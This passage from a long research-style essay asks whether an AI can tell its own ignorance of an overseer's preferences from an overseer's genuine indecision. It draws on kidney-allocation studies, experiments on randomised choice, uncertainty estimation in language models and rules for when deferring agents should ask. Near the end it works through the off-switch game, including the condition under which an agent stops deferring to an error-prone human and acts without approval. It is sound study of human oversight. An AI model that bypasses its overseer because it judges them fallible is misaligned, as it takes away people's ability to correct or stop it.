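| Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 people |

A small neural network fitted another 30 people best, but it doesn't explain their indecision. Simpler baseline models fitted the remaining six best.

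No single explanation works for everyone, and only the first of these models describes indifference or a close call. Someone who fits the second might rank the patients clearly and still hate to turn either away. The last model comes closest to describing an overseer who can't weigh one kind of advantage against another. Its failure doesn't show that such people are rare, because it uses only a patient's worst feature relative to the other patient and ignores how large the patient's advantages are. A more complete model of conflict might have done better.

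The models also fit the data loosely. For the typical participant, the small-difference model gave the held-out answers an average probability (geometric mean) of about 43%, compared with 33% for guessing evenly among three answers. Twenty answers are too few to establish why a particular overseer declines.

### The small-improvement test

Philosophers have a simple test for whether two options are tied. Suppose the overseer won't choose between patient A, who would gain 10 years of life, and patient B, who would gain 20 but has waited less time. The AI then asks about A+, a patient exactly like A who would gain 10 years and one month. The overseer agrees that A+ has a slightly stronger claim than A. If A and B were tied, the extra month should decide the matter:

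if u(A) = u(B) and u(A+) > u(A), then u(A+) > u(B)

An overseer who now chooses A+ over B may well have been indifferent. If they still can't choose, A and B were not tied.

The size of the improvement matters because people don't notice every difference. An overseer who finds A and B almost equally good might ignore one extra month but respond to a year. The AI could therefore improve A in steps until the overseer chooses it, then worsen it in steps until they choose B. If the overseer is undecided only when A would gain between 9 and 11 years, they see A and B as nearly equal in that range. If they are undecided from 4 years to 18, it is hard to believe that they have a precise ranking and merely overlook small differences.

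People show wide ranges like this with money. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants compared sure payments with an even chance of $20 or nothing. They could also let a random draw decide, at odds they set. More than three-quarters used the draw over a range of payments, on average from $5.30 to $12. Someone who found $6 exactly as good as the gamble should have preferred $7 to it, so most of these choices can't have been ties.

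Philosophers disagree about what the overseer does think if A and B are not tied and neither is better. Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* that some options are "on a par", meaning that we can compare them even though neither is better and they are not equal. Careers in accounting and skydiving might be an example. Other philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable.

Chang's reply to them, the Chaining Argument, also applies to the kidney example. A patient like A who would gain only one day from the transplant plainly has a weaker claim than B, so the two are comparable. If the gain is then increased one day at a time to 10 years, and a single day can never turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, A and B are comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". The same reasoning would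 prove that a single grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

Vagueness could also explain the result of the test directly. Just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, there may be no exact number of extra years at which A becomes the better candidate. A and A+ could both be borderline cases, in which case the extra month would not settle the comparison.

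One patient may also really be better by the overseer's own standards, even though the overseer can't work out which. Chang, in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, sets such cases of ignorance aside to argue for parity. An AI can't set them aside when its overseer is looking at a complicated medical file. More time or a clearer summary might settle the choice for a confused overseer, but it would not help one who understands the file and finds the patients on a par. The second overseer could have a settled view without ranking either patient first.

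### Varying an answer on purpose

An overseer may also deliberately answer A once and B the next time. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, found that people often do this. They had 80 students choose between lotteries and paid them for one randomly selected round. In one part of the experiment, they repeated questions without warning, with other questions in between. In another, they asked each question three times in a row, with the students' knowledge.

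When the repeats were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, and 71% did so even when the repeats came in a row. They almost never changed their answers when one lottery was clearly better. They did change them on questions such as the choice between an even chance of $0.50 or $4.50 and a safer lottery that paid between $1.60 and $2.80.

Of the students who varied their answers when questions were repeated in a row, 79% later said they had done so on purpose, mostly to spread their risk. Another 12% said they had changed their mind, and one student reported being indifferent. The students hadn't simply forgotten their answers or thought again, since the median response on the hard questions took seven seconds the first time and two seconds on each repeat, about as long as it took to move the mouse. As a further check, the researchers sometimes offered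 a coin flip that cost about five cents, and 29% of the students paid for it at least once.

Spreading risk makes sense when only one round counts. A student who chose the first lottery twice and the second once had in effect picked a two-thirds chance of the first. If every answer took effect, an overseer would not have this reason to vary their answers, but could have a moral one. In a smaller experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva asked 57 students to choose between $13 for each of three people and a split that gave $17 to the student, $27 to one stranger and $1 to another. When asked three times in a row, 42% varied their answers.

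An overseer who believes that two patients deserve an equal chance, but who can answer only A or B, might choose each patient half the time. To an AI that learns from repeated answers, they would look much like a wavering overseer, although they have a settled view about how to decide. An option to flip a coin would reveal the difference if the first overseer always took it.

Economists don't agree on how much of the variation is deliberate. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, reproduced the original pattern and found that task difficulty didn't explain it. Their participants varied their answers when the prominent features of the lotteries pulled in different directions. Adeney, by contrast, designed an experiment in *Motivating Mixtures* to separate the main explanations, and attributed most mixing to ordinary randomness in choice and only a small share to missing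 rankings. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that they can't rule out a fresh random influence on every answer, even when the same question comes three times in a row. The two-second responses and the students' own explanations make that less likely.

### Saying "I don't know" with money at stake

People can choose to let a coin decide because they want to randomise or because they can't rank the options, and these two reasons are hard to separate. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tried to separate them by offering participants a bet with known odds, a bet with unknown odds, or an even chance of getting either. About half showed a pattern of choices that fits a model in which people can't rank some options.

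In models of this kind, a person has a range of probabilities in mind and ranks one bet above another only if it is better across the whole range. Suppose someone thinks that the unknown chance of winning is between 40% and 60%. They can't rank that bet against a known 50% chance of the same prize, because it would be better at one end of the range and worse at the other. They still can't rank the two if the known chance rises to 52%, so they fail the small-improvement test. Cettolin and Riedl found that mistakes and distorted views of probability could not explain the pattern. But the person in this example can't rank the bets because they are unsure of the odds, whereas the kidney overseer already has all the figures.

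Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 people to compare pairs of gambles. They could rank either gamble first, rank the two "exactly the same", or say they didn't know how they ranked them. The payment scheme resembled an AI that learns from its overseer. An algorithm estimated each person's preferences from their answers and used the estimate to choose a gamble for them in a question they had never seen. It ignored every "don't know", so participants had a reason to give that answer when a guess might distort the estimate.

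Over 50 comparisons, 39% of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but these answers made up only about 3% of the total. People distinguished not knowing from a tie. When both gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They tended to call similar gambles equal and to say "don't know" about very different ones. Response time did little to distinguish the answers, averaging 8.8 seconds for a ranking, 9.7 for "the same" and 10.5 for "don't know".

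Many more people declined to choose when the comparisons were harder. When the researchers replaced some of the payments with confusing formulas, about half of a new group said "don't know". In a simpler comparison, each gamble paid $14 in one case and a hidden amount in the other, and the two hidden amounts differed. 36% said "don't know", but 51% ranked the gambles the same, presumably because they had no reason to favour either. So people can explicitly report a tie when they don't know which option is better.

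The ordinary gambles depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Giving people exact odds instead barely changed the share who ever said "don't know" (37%, compared with 39%), so missing facts were not the main cause of those answers. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people were mostly unsure how much risk they wanted to take. An AI could not remove that kind of doubt by supplying better information.

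Participants also made the same comparisons without the options to report a tie or say "don't know". They reversed 14% of the rankings they had stated freely, mostly in the comparisons on which other people had said "don't know" (correlations of 0.80 and 0.83 for two sets of gambles). Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that people may lack rankings without realising it, and that 98% of participants lacked at least one if reversals count as missing rankings. That figure is too high, because someone with a firm ranking of every pair who slipped 5% of the time would have a 90% chance of at least one reversal in 45 comparisons. The correlations are better evidence of missing rankings, although close calls could also produce both reversals and "don't know" answers.

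### Reading a refusal

When someone who declines to choose leaves the decision to someone else, they also pass on the blame. McElfresh and colleagues cite research in which people facing moral choices did not want to "play god" and preferred somebody or something else to be responsible. In their 2022 overview, Agranov and Ortoleva describe a study in which about a third of participants randomised between keeping €7.50 and giving €5 each to themselves and another person. Only 6% randomised when choosing between money and a mug for themselves. An overseer who refuses to choose between patients may therefore have a clear preference but not want to be the one who acts on it.

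Declining can also save effort. Someone with hundreds of comparisons left might press "flip a coin" to finish sooner. This probably wasn't the main reason people declined in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, because the 27% of participants who took the trouble to open the longer explanation of the algorithm were about seven percentage points more likely to say "don't know". An overseer who answers questions all day may behave differently from someone doing a half-hour experiment.

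The label on the option matters too. Agranov and Ortoleva compare two studies in which declining to choose led to a random draw. In one, 53% of participants chose a free coin flip, while in the other, people chose "I am not sure what to choose" less than 10% of the time. The studies differed in other ways, so the wording may not account for the whole gap. Still, the rate at which overseers press a particular button is an unreliable estimate of the share of questions they haven't settled.

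An AI could learn more by offering separate answers for a tie, for not knowing and for leaving the matter to chance, then following up with a small improvement and a forced choice. Different overseers should respond roughly as follows:

| Overseer | First answer | After a small improvement to A | If forced to choose between the original patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | "Equally good" | Chooses A | Either patient |
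| Close call, leaning towards A | A, or "equally good" | Chooses A, or needs a larger improvement | Usually A |
| No ranking | "I don't know" | Still doesn't know | Depends on the day or the wording |
| Wants a fair lottery | "Flip a coin" | Still wants the coin | Perhaps alternates |
| Prefers A but avoids blame | Any answer that passes on the decision | Still declines | A |

The last three overseers all keep declining after the improvement, so an AI using the small-improvement test can mistake a wish for fairness or a fear of blame for a missing ranking. Repeated forced choices should identify the overseer who avoids blame, if the AI first makes clear that the answers are confidential and won't decide a real case. The AI may have to ask for a reason to recognise the overseer who wants a lottery. An overseer who never declines may still lack a settled view, since most of Nielsen and Rigotti's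 participants never said "don't know" and nearly all of them reversed at least one ranking.

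## Whether AI models can tell the two cases apart

An AI could skip much of this questioning if it could predict which questions its overseer hasn't settled. Researchers have mostly tested a similar ability with factual questions, some with one right answer and some with several. They check whether a language model's uncertainty comes from gaps in its knowledge or from the question having several acceptable answers.

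### Questions with several right answers

A question can have several answers because its wording is ambiguous. "When did the series The Office end?" could refer to the British or the American version. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) had a language model list the possible readings of a question, then grouped those that meant the same thing. They rated a question as more ambiguous when the list contained more distinct readings and was spread more evenly across them. On three benchmarks this approach scored 63.34 on average, where 50 is guessing and 100 means that every ambiguous question ranks above every clear one. Methods that also answered each reading and compared the answers scored 60.85. Nahum and colleagues argue that comparing answers can miss ambiguity, because a model that doesn't know when either series ended may give the same guess for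 both.

An AI could use this method to check its questions before asking them. For example, it might notice that "who should get the kidney?" could also mean "who would get it under hospital rules?" But Nahum and colleagues leave out clear questions with several valid answers, and the kidney question can be one of these, since an overseer can understand it perfectly and still answer differently next week.

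*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested clear and ambiguous questions separately. The researchers built 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had several right answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), one had a single right answer, and one left out so much context that nobody could answer it without clarification. They compared 16 ways to estimate a model's uncertainty, including its stated confidence and how much its repeated answers differed in meaning. A good estimate should be high when the model's answer is wrong.

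An earlier study, *The Illusion of Certainty* by Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), measured the model's ignorance more directly. It estimated the correct share for each answer from how often Wikipedia supports it. For a princess in the film *Frozen*, this gave Elsa 67% and Anna 33%. The further a model's probabilities are from these shares, the more ignorant it is by this measure. A model that matches them exactly counts as having no ignorance about the question, even though its answers vary. The study then paired questions and checked how often each estimate correctly identified which one the model was more ignorant about.

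| Study | Score for guessing | One right answer | Several right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goloburda and colleagues | 0 | 0.45 to 0.64 | 0.26 to 0.43 |
| Tomov and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.65 to 0.91 | 0.49 to 0.67 |

A perfect score is 1 in both studies. In the tests by Goloburda and colleagues, the score for stated confidence fell the most, from 0.61 to 0.26, and went from second best to worst. Asking an AI how sure it is of the overseer's answer may therefore be a poor way to learn how well it knows the overseer. In the study by Tomov and colleagues, many estimates of uncertainty on the most ambiguous questions were higher where the model knew more, when they should have been lower.

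Most of the models in these two studies were fairly small, and the largest are now well behind the best available. Wikipedia is only a rough guide to how often each answer should come up. But Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula that uses only a model's prediction can separate the two cases, whatever the model's size. Any prediction matches one possible truth exactly and is far from another, just as 50% is right for the wavering overseer and wrong for the firm one.

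Combining several models doesn't necessarily help tell the two cases apart. If half of them are certain of A and half are certain of B, they disagree as much as possible, which would normally indicate ignorance. But their average prediction of 50% is exactly right for the wavering overseer. Training on pairs of answers avoids this problem.

A model's uncertainty is more useful when combined with information about which questions are ambiguous. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* that uncertainty scores predicted errors better on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. Adding information about ambiguity improved some scores by more than 10 points.

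In a small Llama model, none of the usual uncertainty scores did better than 0.55 at picking out ambiguous questions in one benchmark, where 0.5 is guessing. Measures of the model's internal activity did better, reaching up to 0.73. But on yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?", the best single signal reached only 0.60. Those questions are probably the closest in these tests to a contested judgment, though there were only 100 of them.

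### Learning to predict disagreement

Developers can also give a model a separate output for each kind of uncertainty. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, using DistilBERT, a small language model whose weights they kept fixed. They added one part that learned to predict the size of the system's errors and another that learned to predict how much human annotators disagreed. If three of five annotators called a remark about a restaurant's food positive and two called it unclear, the second part had to predict the entropy of a 60–40 split. Each part had its own training signal, which did not affect the other part.

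The researchers tested the system on restaurant reviews (CEBaB), hate speech (HateXplain), emotions in online comments (GoEmotions) and the two sets of questions from Tomov and colleagues. With standard methods, the estimates of ignorance and of ambiguity rose and fell together, at correlations between 0.75 and 0.84. With a separate part of the system for each estimate, the correlation was between 0.05 and 0.08, partly because training directly penalized correlation. Without that penalty, it was between 0.12 and 0.23 on the restaurant reviews.

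A low correlation between the two estimates doesn't show that either is right, since two sets of random numbers would have one too. The correlation between predicted disagreement and the annotators' actual disagreement is more informative. It was between 0.68 and 0.74 on the first three datasets, compared with 0.33 to 0.45 for the best competing method. So a model can learn to predict fairly well when annotators will disagree, though this one had the advantage of being trained on exactly that target. On the two question sets, its predictions correlated 0.45 and 0.42 with the ambiguity measured from Wikipedia.

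The other estimate, of the model's own ignorance, improved much less. Its correlation with actual errors was between 0.33 and 0.38, compared with 0.22 to 0.33 for the other methods. It would also fail to distinguish a single firm overseer from a single wavering one. An AI that gives each patient 50% is off by 0.5 whichever patient either overseer names, so a part of the model that learned from these errors would estimate the same high ignorance for both.

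The disagreement estimate would also need a new training target, because annotators can disagree with one another even if none of them ever changes an answer. Builders could train it on how often the overseer changes their own answers, but they would first have to collect the overseer's repeated answers to many questions.

### Predicting one person's answers

A person's inconsistency limits how accurately an AI can predict their answers. If they answer A in one session and B in the next, a single prediction can match only one. Researchers can allow for this by dividing the AI's accuracy by the rate at which the person repeats their own answers. If the person repeats an answer 80% of the time and the AI is right 68% of the time, the AI's adjusted accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. Park and colleagues (2024) used this adjustment for simulated people based on interview transcripts.

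The adjustment makes scores for steady and unsteady people easier to compare, but it doesn't show how many of the AI's errors come from ignorance. Two overseers can both repeat their answers 80% of the time, and an AI can predict each of them with 68% accuracy, for different reasons:

| Overseer | Best possible accuracy | Errors from answer variability | Errors from the AI's ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
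| Leans 89 to 11 on every question | 89% | 11% | 21% |
| Firm on 60% of questions, tosses a coin on the rest | 80% | 20% | 12% |

The AI scores 85% in both cases, but it has more left to learn about the overseer who leans. The table also shows that an AI can exceed the benchmark set by the person's own consistency. If it always predicted the leaning overseer's usual answer, it would be right 89% of the time, which is 111% of the benchmark.

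A more direct test would be to ask the AI in advance which answers will change. Suppose the overseer in the second row answers 200 questions twice and tosses a coin each time for 80 of them, so about 40 answers change. An AI that knew exactly which 80 questions were unsettled would still see about half of those answers repeated, so it would score 87.5 out of 100 for predicting the changes on the scale that Nahum and colleagues used. Researchers would need to judge real models against that figure.

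Mukherjee and colleagues' work on annotators comes close to addressing whether models can tell the two cases apart, but it predicts disagreement between people rather than whether one person has a settled view. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, models made more errors on participants whose responses were unstable, but this doesn't show that the models could have identified those participants in advance.

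In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could predict when a person would choose to flip a coin. They trained four language models on the first 30 answers from each of McElfresh and colleagues' 132 participants, then had the models predict the last 10. When a coin flip was one of the options, training raised the models' accuracy from 41–46% to 56–66%. A small neural network trained on the same data did slightly better than the best of them, at 67%.

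The trained models often predicted a coin flip, but more than 60% of those predictions were on questions where the person had picked a patient. The models also missed more than 75% of the coin flips that people chose. Suppose an overseer wants a coin flip on 30 of 100 questions, roughly the rate in McElfresh and colleagues' smaller experiment. A model with these error rates might predict a flip on 18 questions and be right on 7. Picking 18 questions at random would get between five and six right on average.

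These results may understate what the models learned. The prompts described the two patients but not the person choosing between them, so a model couldn't predict different answers from two people who saw the same pair. Each person also answered 40 different questions, so the data don't show how often someone who chose to flip a coin would do so again for the same pair. If people are inconsistent about when they flip a coin, even a perfect model of them would fail to predict many of the flips.

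### When models decline to choose

Before this training, none of the four models ever chose the coin. Dickerson and colleagues found nearly the same result in larger models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin more often than the others, but much less often than people did. The models rarely declined even when the researchers replaced the coin with "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information".

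Asking the same model repeatedly didn't reveal much uncertainty either. When there was no coin option, people chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. A builder who asked one of them the same question ten times to see whether an overseer might waver would usually get the same answer each time. On several of the pairs that had divided people in the study by Boerstler and colleagues, most models consistently favoured the patient most people had not chosen.

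Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), who had all worked on the earlier study, found almost the opposite in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*. Their two kidney patients had the same medical prospects and differed only in that one had smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs. The models chose to decide randomly in 83% of trials, while most people (68%) gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit.

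The researchers repeated the test on five of the models with different wordings of the third option. The models chose it in 79% of trials when it read "decide randomly", 78% for "leave it to chance", 74% for "flip a coin" and 59% for "decline to choose".

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two studies to how the patients differed. In the earlier study, the patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents, which gave the models grounds to prefer one. In the later one, the only difference was a harmful habit, and the models rated it unfair to decide on that basis (5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people). When models that held the patient responsible still chose to randomise, they nearly always acknowledged the responsibility in their written reasoning and then appealed to fairness.

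That makes the models resemble the overseer who wants a fair lottery, and such an overseer has a settled view. The drop to 59% for "decline to choose" fits this explanation, since that option doesn't promise the patients an equal chance. But most of the models in the later study were also newer, so the change of patients may not explain the whole difference. Giving the same models both kinds of pairs would be a better test. The share of random choices also depended on the format, falling from 83% to 64% when every question came in a separate conversation.

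A model's own choices need not affect its predictions about an overseer. It could always pick a patient itself and still correctly predict that a particular person would want to flip a coin. But if it has little information about the overseer, it may predict whatever it would choose itself. It would then name a patient when the overseer was undecided, and might predict a random choice when the overseer had a clear preference. Asking it again would probably not expose the mistake, since it would tend to repeat its answer.

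### Predicting approval

Claude Code's automated check for risky actions doesn't predict what the user would say, so it doesn't have to distinguish a user whose view is unknown from one who has no settled view.

A system that predicted users' approval from their past answers would have misleading data to learn from. People in Anthropic's test missed most of the planted dangerous commands, so many of their approvals probably didn't reflect a view about the command. Such approvals can still look like firm views because they are predictable and consistent. At the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports, a model that always predicted approval would be right 97% of the time. A user who approved a random 97% of requests without reading them would, if asked twice, give the same answer 94% of the time.

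## What deferring agents do with each kind of uncertainty

A deferring agent acts alone when it is confident of the overseer's choice and otherwise asks. Researchers have proposed several rules for when to ask, and these rules treat a wavering overseer very differently. To compare them, suppose that pairs of patients just like A and B keep arriving at the hospital. For each pair, the agent can either pick a patient itself or ask the overseer to pick.

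### Asking below a confidence threshold

The simplest rule sets a confidence threshold, say 90%. The agent acts alone if it thinks the overseer is at least 90% likely to choose a particular patient, and otherwise asks. It starts at 50% with both the firm and the wavering overseer, so it asks both. One answer from the firm overseer takes its prediction to 100%, and it never has to ask about such a pair again. With the wavering overseer, the prediction is still 50% after a thousand answers, because 50% is correct. The agent therefore keeps asking the wavering overseer, even though more answers don't improve its prediction.

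The same problem can arise with overseers who are much steadier than this. The leaning overseer names the same patient nine times in ten, so an agent with a threshold of 95% would never stop asking. In the second kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants chose their usual patient about 86% of the time on the evenly split pair. At a threshold of 90%, an agent that knew each participant's habits perfectly would still keep asking many of them.

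The agent would stop asking if the overseer began to give the same answer every time, perhaps to end the questioning. It would then treat the question as settled, even though its repeated queries had produced the consistent answers.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes several experimental systems with related rules. In a 2017 system by Zhang and Cho, the agent estimates its own error and asks for help when the estimate is above a threshold. Hoque and colleagues added a second, lower threshold in 2021. Once their agent starts asking, it continues until the estimate falls below the lower threshold, which gives the human fewer but longer periods of questions. If the overseer wavers, the estimate might never fall that far, and the agent would keep asking.

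In a 2019 system by Menda and colleagues, the agent defers when several trained models disagree enough. This disagreement could distinguish the AI's ignorance from the overseer's lack of a settled view if each model outputs probabilities, because models that all give patient A 50% agree with each other. If each model outputs only a choice of patient, the models may keep disagreeing about an overseer who wavers, even with more training.

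In a more recent design, the agent asks for help when a case is unfamiliar, regardless of its confidence. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) deals with mistakes that nobody can undo, such as crashing a car or giving a kidney to the wrong patient. An agent can't learn to avoid such mistakes by trial and error, so this one asks a human mentor about any case that is too different from the ones it has seen, and applies what it learns to similar cases.

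They prove that the number of queries and the agent's regret, which is the total reward it loses compared with the mentor, both grow more slowly than the number of decisions. But the guarantee can remain weak until the agent has made many decisions. If T is the number of decisions and n is the number of dimensions that describe a case, the bound on regret grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With five dimensions, the bound on average regret per decision shrinks as T^(−1/12), so halving it takes 4,096 times as many decisions.

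In this model, the mentor follows a fixed rule that gives one answer for each case, so unsettled questions can't arise. If the overseer wavered, the agent would at least stop asking, because a pair becomes familiar even when the answers vary. But it might apply one day's answer to every similar pair, as if that were the overseer's settled view.

### Acting only where the models agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that distinguishes the firm overseer from the wavering one. It keeps a set of models of the overseer, each of which assigns a probability to every possible choice. Each model also has a weight, which is the imitator's estimate of how likely that model is to be the true one.

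Suppose the imitator starts with three models, "always A", "always B" and "50/50", each with a weight of one third. When the overseer answers A, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to A, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. "Always A" rises to two thirds, "50/50" stays at one third and "always B" drops to zero. Only the overseer's answers change the weights, so the imitator can't become more confident by observing its own choices.

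The imitator then shortlists every model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all the models with larger weights. A small α makes the imitator more cautious, because it keeps unlikely models on the list. The imitator makes each possible choice itself with the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives that choice. It asks the overseer with the remaining probability.

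| Models on the shortlist | Picks A itself | Picks B itself | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always A" and "always B" | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| "50/50" only | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| "90/10" and "10/90" | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| "Always A" and "50/50" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

With equal weights, the first three shortlists all predict A with a probability of 50%, so a confidence threshold would treat them alike. The imitator asks the overseer when its models disagree about the overseer and stops asking when they agree, even if they all give A a probability of 50%.

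With the same three starting models and α = 0.01, the imitator always asks about the first pair. If the firm overseer answers A, the imitator picks A for about half of the following pairs and asks about the others. After seven answers of A, the weight of "50/50" has fallen below the cut-off, and the imitator picks A every time. With the wavering overseer, the first answer that contradicts an earlier one eliminates both "always A" and "always B". This takes about three queries on average, and the imitator never asks again. It therefore asks fewer questions of the overseer who has no settled view than of the one who has.

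There is a 1 in 64 chance that the wavering overseer's first seven answers all match. The imitator would then drop the correct model and permanently treat this overseer as firm. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, a true model with starting weight w stays on the shortlist throughout with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. In this example, that lower bound is 97%, and the actual probability for the wavering overseer is 98.4%.

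They also prove that the imitator's queries become rarer over time. If q is the probability that it asks about a given case, the expected sum of q³ over all cases is finite, so q must shrink towards zero. Their upper bound on this sum can be extremely loose, though. In the three-model example it is 168 million, while the true sum for the firm overseer is about 2.5.

As long as the true model stays on the shortlist, the imitator's choices come to match the overseer's probabilities. Anything that would be extremely unlikely if the overseer made every choice stays unlikely when the imitator takes over, though the guarantee allows it to be more likely than it was under the overseer. So if the overseer would almost never choose a patient who stands to gain one day over a patient who stands to gain 20 years, the imitator would rarely do so either.

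These results don't require the overseer's answers to be independent. Each model can use the entire history, so the collection can include models of overseers who repeat a remembered answer or change their minds partway through. Methods based on pairs of answers would give misleading results for both kinds of overseer.

The proofs assume that the collection contains an exactly correct model of the overseer. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, and that builders have to guess the true model's starting weight to choose a good α. A collection without such a model can mislead the imitator. If the imitator has only the "90/10" and "10/90" models and the overseer is wavering, one of the models will drop off the shortlist as soon as either patient leads by three answers, which takes nine queries on average. The imitator then stops asking and favours one patient 90% of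 the time, although the overseer favours neither.

### Copying the variation

Even when everything works, the imitator handles an unsettled question by reproducing the overseer's variation. Cohen and colleagues illustrate their method with a case where this is the right thing to do. An employee at a travel agency chooses what kinds of restaurant to recommend to three clients, who want some variety from night to night. Each client wants each of four features, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star, one third of the time, two thirds of the time or always. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly don't match those frequencies.

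The imitator started with about half a million models of the employee. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 time steps, it asked an average of about 487 times, which was fewer than 5% of the requests, and no client left. At one point, the models on its shortlist assigned probabilities between 11% and 44% to one combination of features. The imitator followed its rule and chose that combination on its own only 11% of the time.

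The employee varies the recommendations because the clients want variety, while the overseer in the kidney example may vary their choices because they can't decide or are tired. The imitator doesn't distinguish these reasons. If an overseer clicks on the wrong patient one time in ten, the imitator learns to do the same. If it learned from a user who approved a random 97% of a coding agent's commands without reading them, it would also approve a random 97%. When the overseer is undecided, the imitator makes the random choice itself, and its design includes no check on whether it should.

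### Asking when the answer would be informative

Another approach chooses questions by how much the agent expects to learn from them. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studies robots that learn what a person wants by showing them two movements and asking which is better. An older method picks the question that is expected to rule out the most possibilities, but it can produce questions that people can't answer. For example, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate might ask whether someone prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this method gives its top score to a question with two identical options.

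Their alternative subtracts the person's expected uncertainty about the answer from the robot's, which leaves the expected information from one answer, as in the entropy split. Bıyık and colleagues also give each query a cost, to reflect things like the person's time, and prove that the robot should stop when no available query is worth its cost. Suppose that each query in the kidney example costs the equivalent of 0.3 bits:

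| Overseer | Expected information from the first answer | From the second answer | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| Leaning | 0.53 bits | 0.21 bits | 1 |
| Wavering | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

The people who tested the method liked it, though only 15 tried it in the simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot. Each answered 30 questions, half chosen by the older method and half chosen for information, and found the ones chosen for information easier. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

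Bıyık and colleagues point out that the method works only as well as its model of the person. Their model is the scoring formula from the kidney studies in another form, so it represents only one kind of hard question, the near-tie. It leaves out the difficulty of someone who can't weigh one advantage against another.

Suppose patient A has waited 10 years longer than patient B, but B would gain 20 more years of life. If the agent doesn't know which advantage counts for more with the overseer, its model will predict that the overseer would confidently choose A under some weights and B under others. The agent will therefore expect the question to be easy for the overseer and the answer to be informative. But an overseer with no settled way of trading waiting time against years of life might find it the hardest question of all. In the gambling experiment by Nielsen and Rigotti, people likewise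 tended to say "don't know" about options that were very different. If the overseer happens to answer A, the agent will treat this as strong evidence about the overseer's weights, even though the overseer might have said B the next day.

Bıyık and colleagues also tested an "About Equal" button with simulated users, but it doesn't solve this problem. Under a typical setting of their formula, people press it 46% of the time when the scores are equal and about 4% when they differ by 4. So an agent that saw an undecided overseer press it would conclude that ten years of waiting and 20 years of life roughly cancel out.

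A robot that has learned the weights also acts differently from the imitator, because it always picks the option with the higher score, however small the difference. If the overseer favours A 60% of the time, the robot picks A every time, while the imitator would pick B for 40% of the pairs.

### Deferring to someone who makes mistakes

Besides choosing between patients when the agent asks, the overseer may need to stop the agent from carrying out a plan of its own. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to let it continue or switch it off. The robot tries to do what is best for the human but is unsure how good its plan is.

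Suppose the kidney agent plans to give the kidney to patient A. Switching it off leaves the decision to the hospital's usual procedure, which is worth 0. The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that its plan is worth +1 to the overseer and a 20% chance that it is worth −1. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. Waiting for an overseer who never makes mistakes is worth 0.8, because the overseer blocks the plan whenever it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such an overseer is never worse than acting immediately or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks its plan could be good or bad.

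Now suppose that the overseer makes the wrong decision at a rate of e, blocking good plans and allowing bad ones equally often. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × e = 0.8 − e

This is less than 0.6 once e is above 0.2, so the agent stops deferring. More generally, an agent whose confidence p in its plan is above 50% stops deferring once e exceeds 1 − p, which is when it considers the overseer more likely than itself to be wrong.

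Sometimes this is sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. In their model of human error, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, so an overseer who was wrong 20% of the time about plans worth +1 or −1 would be wrong only about 1.5% of the time about plans worth +3 or −3.

They also consider a human whose decision doesn't depend on the plan's value. Waiting for this person is never better than the robot's best other option, because it leaves the decision to chance. In the kidney example, an overseer who tosses a coin has an e of 0.5, so waiting is worth 0.3 and acting 0.6.

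The robot's own uncertainty, by contrast, gives it more reason to defer. If it thinks its plan is equally likely to be good or bad, acting is worth 0 and waiting is worth 0.5 − e, so it has no reason to bypass an overseer who does at least as well as chance. But builders can't simply make an agent as uncertain as possible, because that would make it much less useful.

### Mistaking indecision for error

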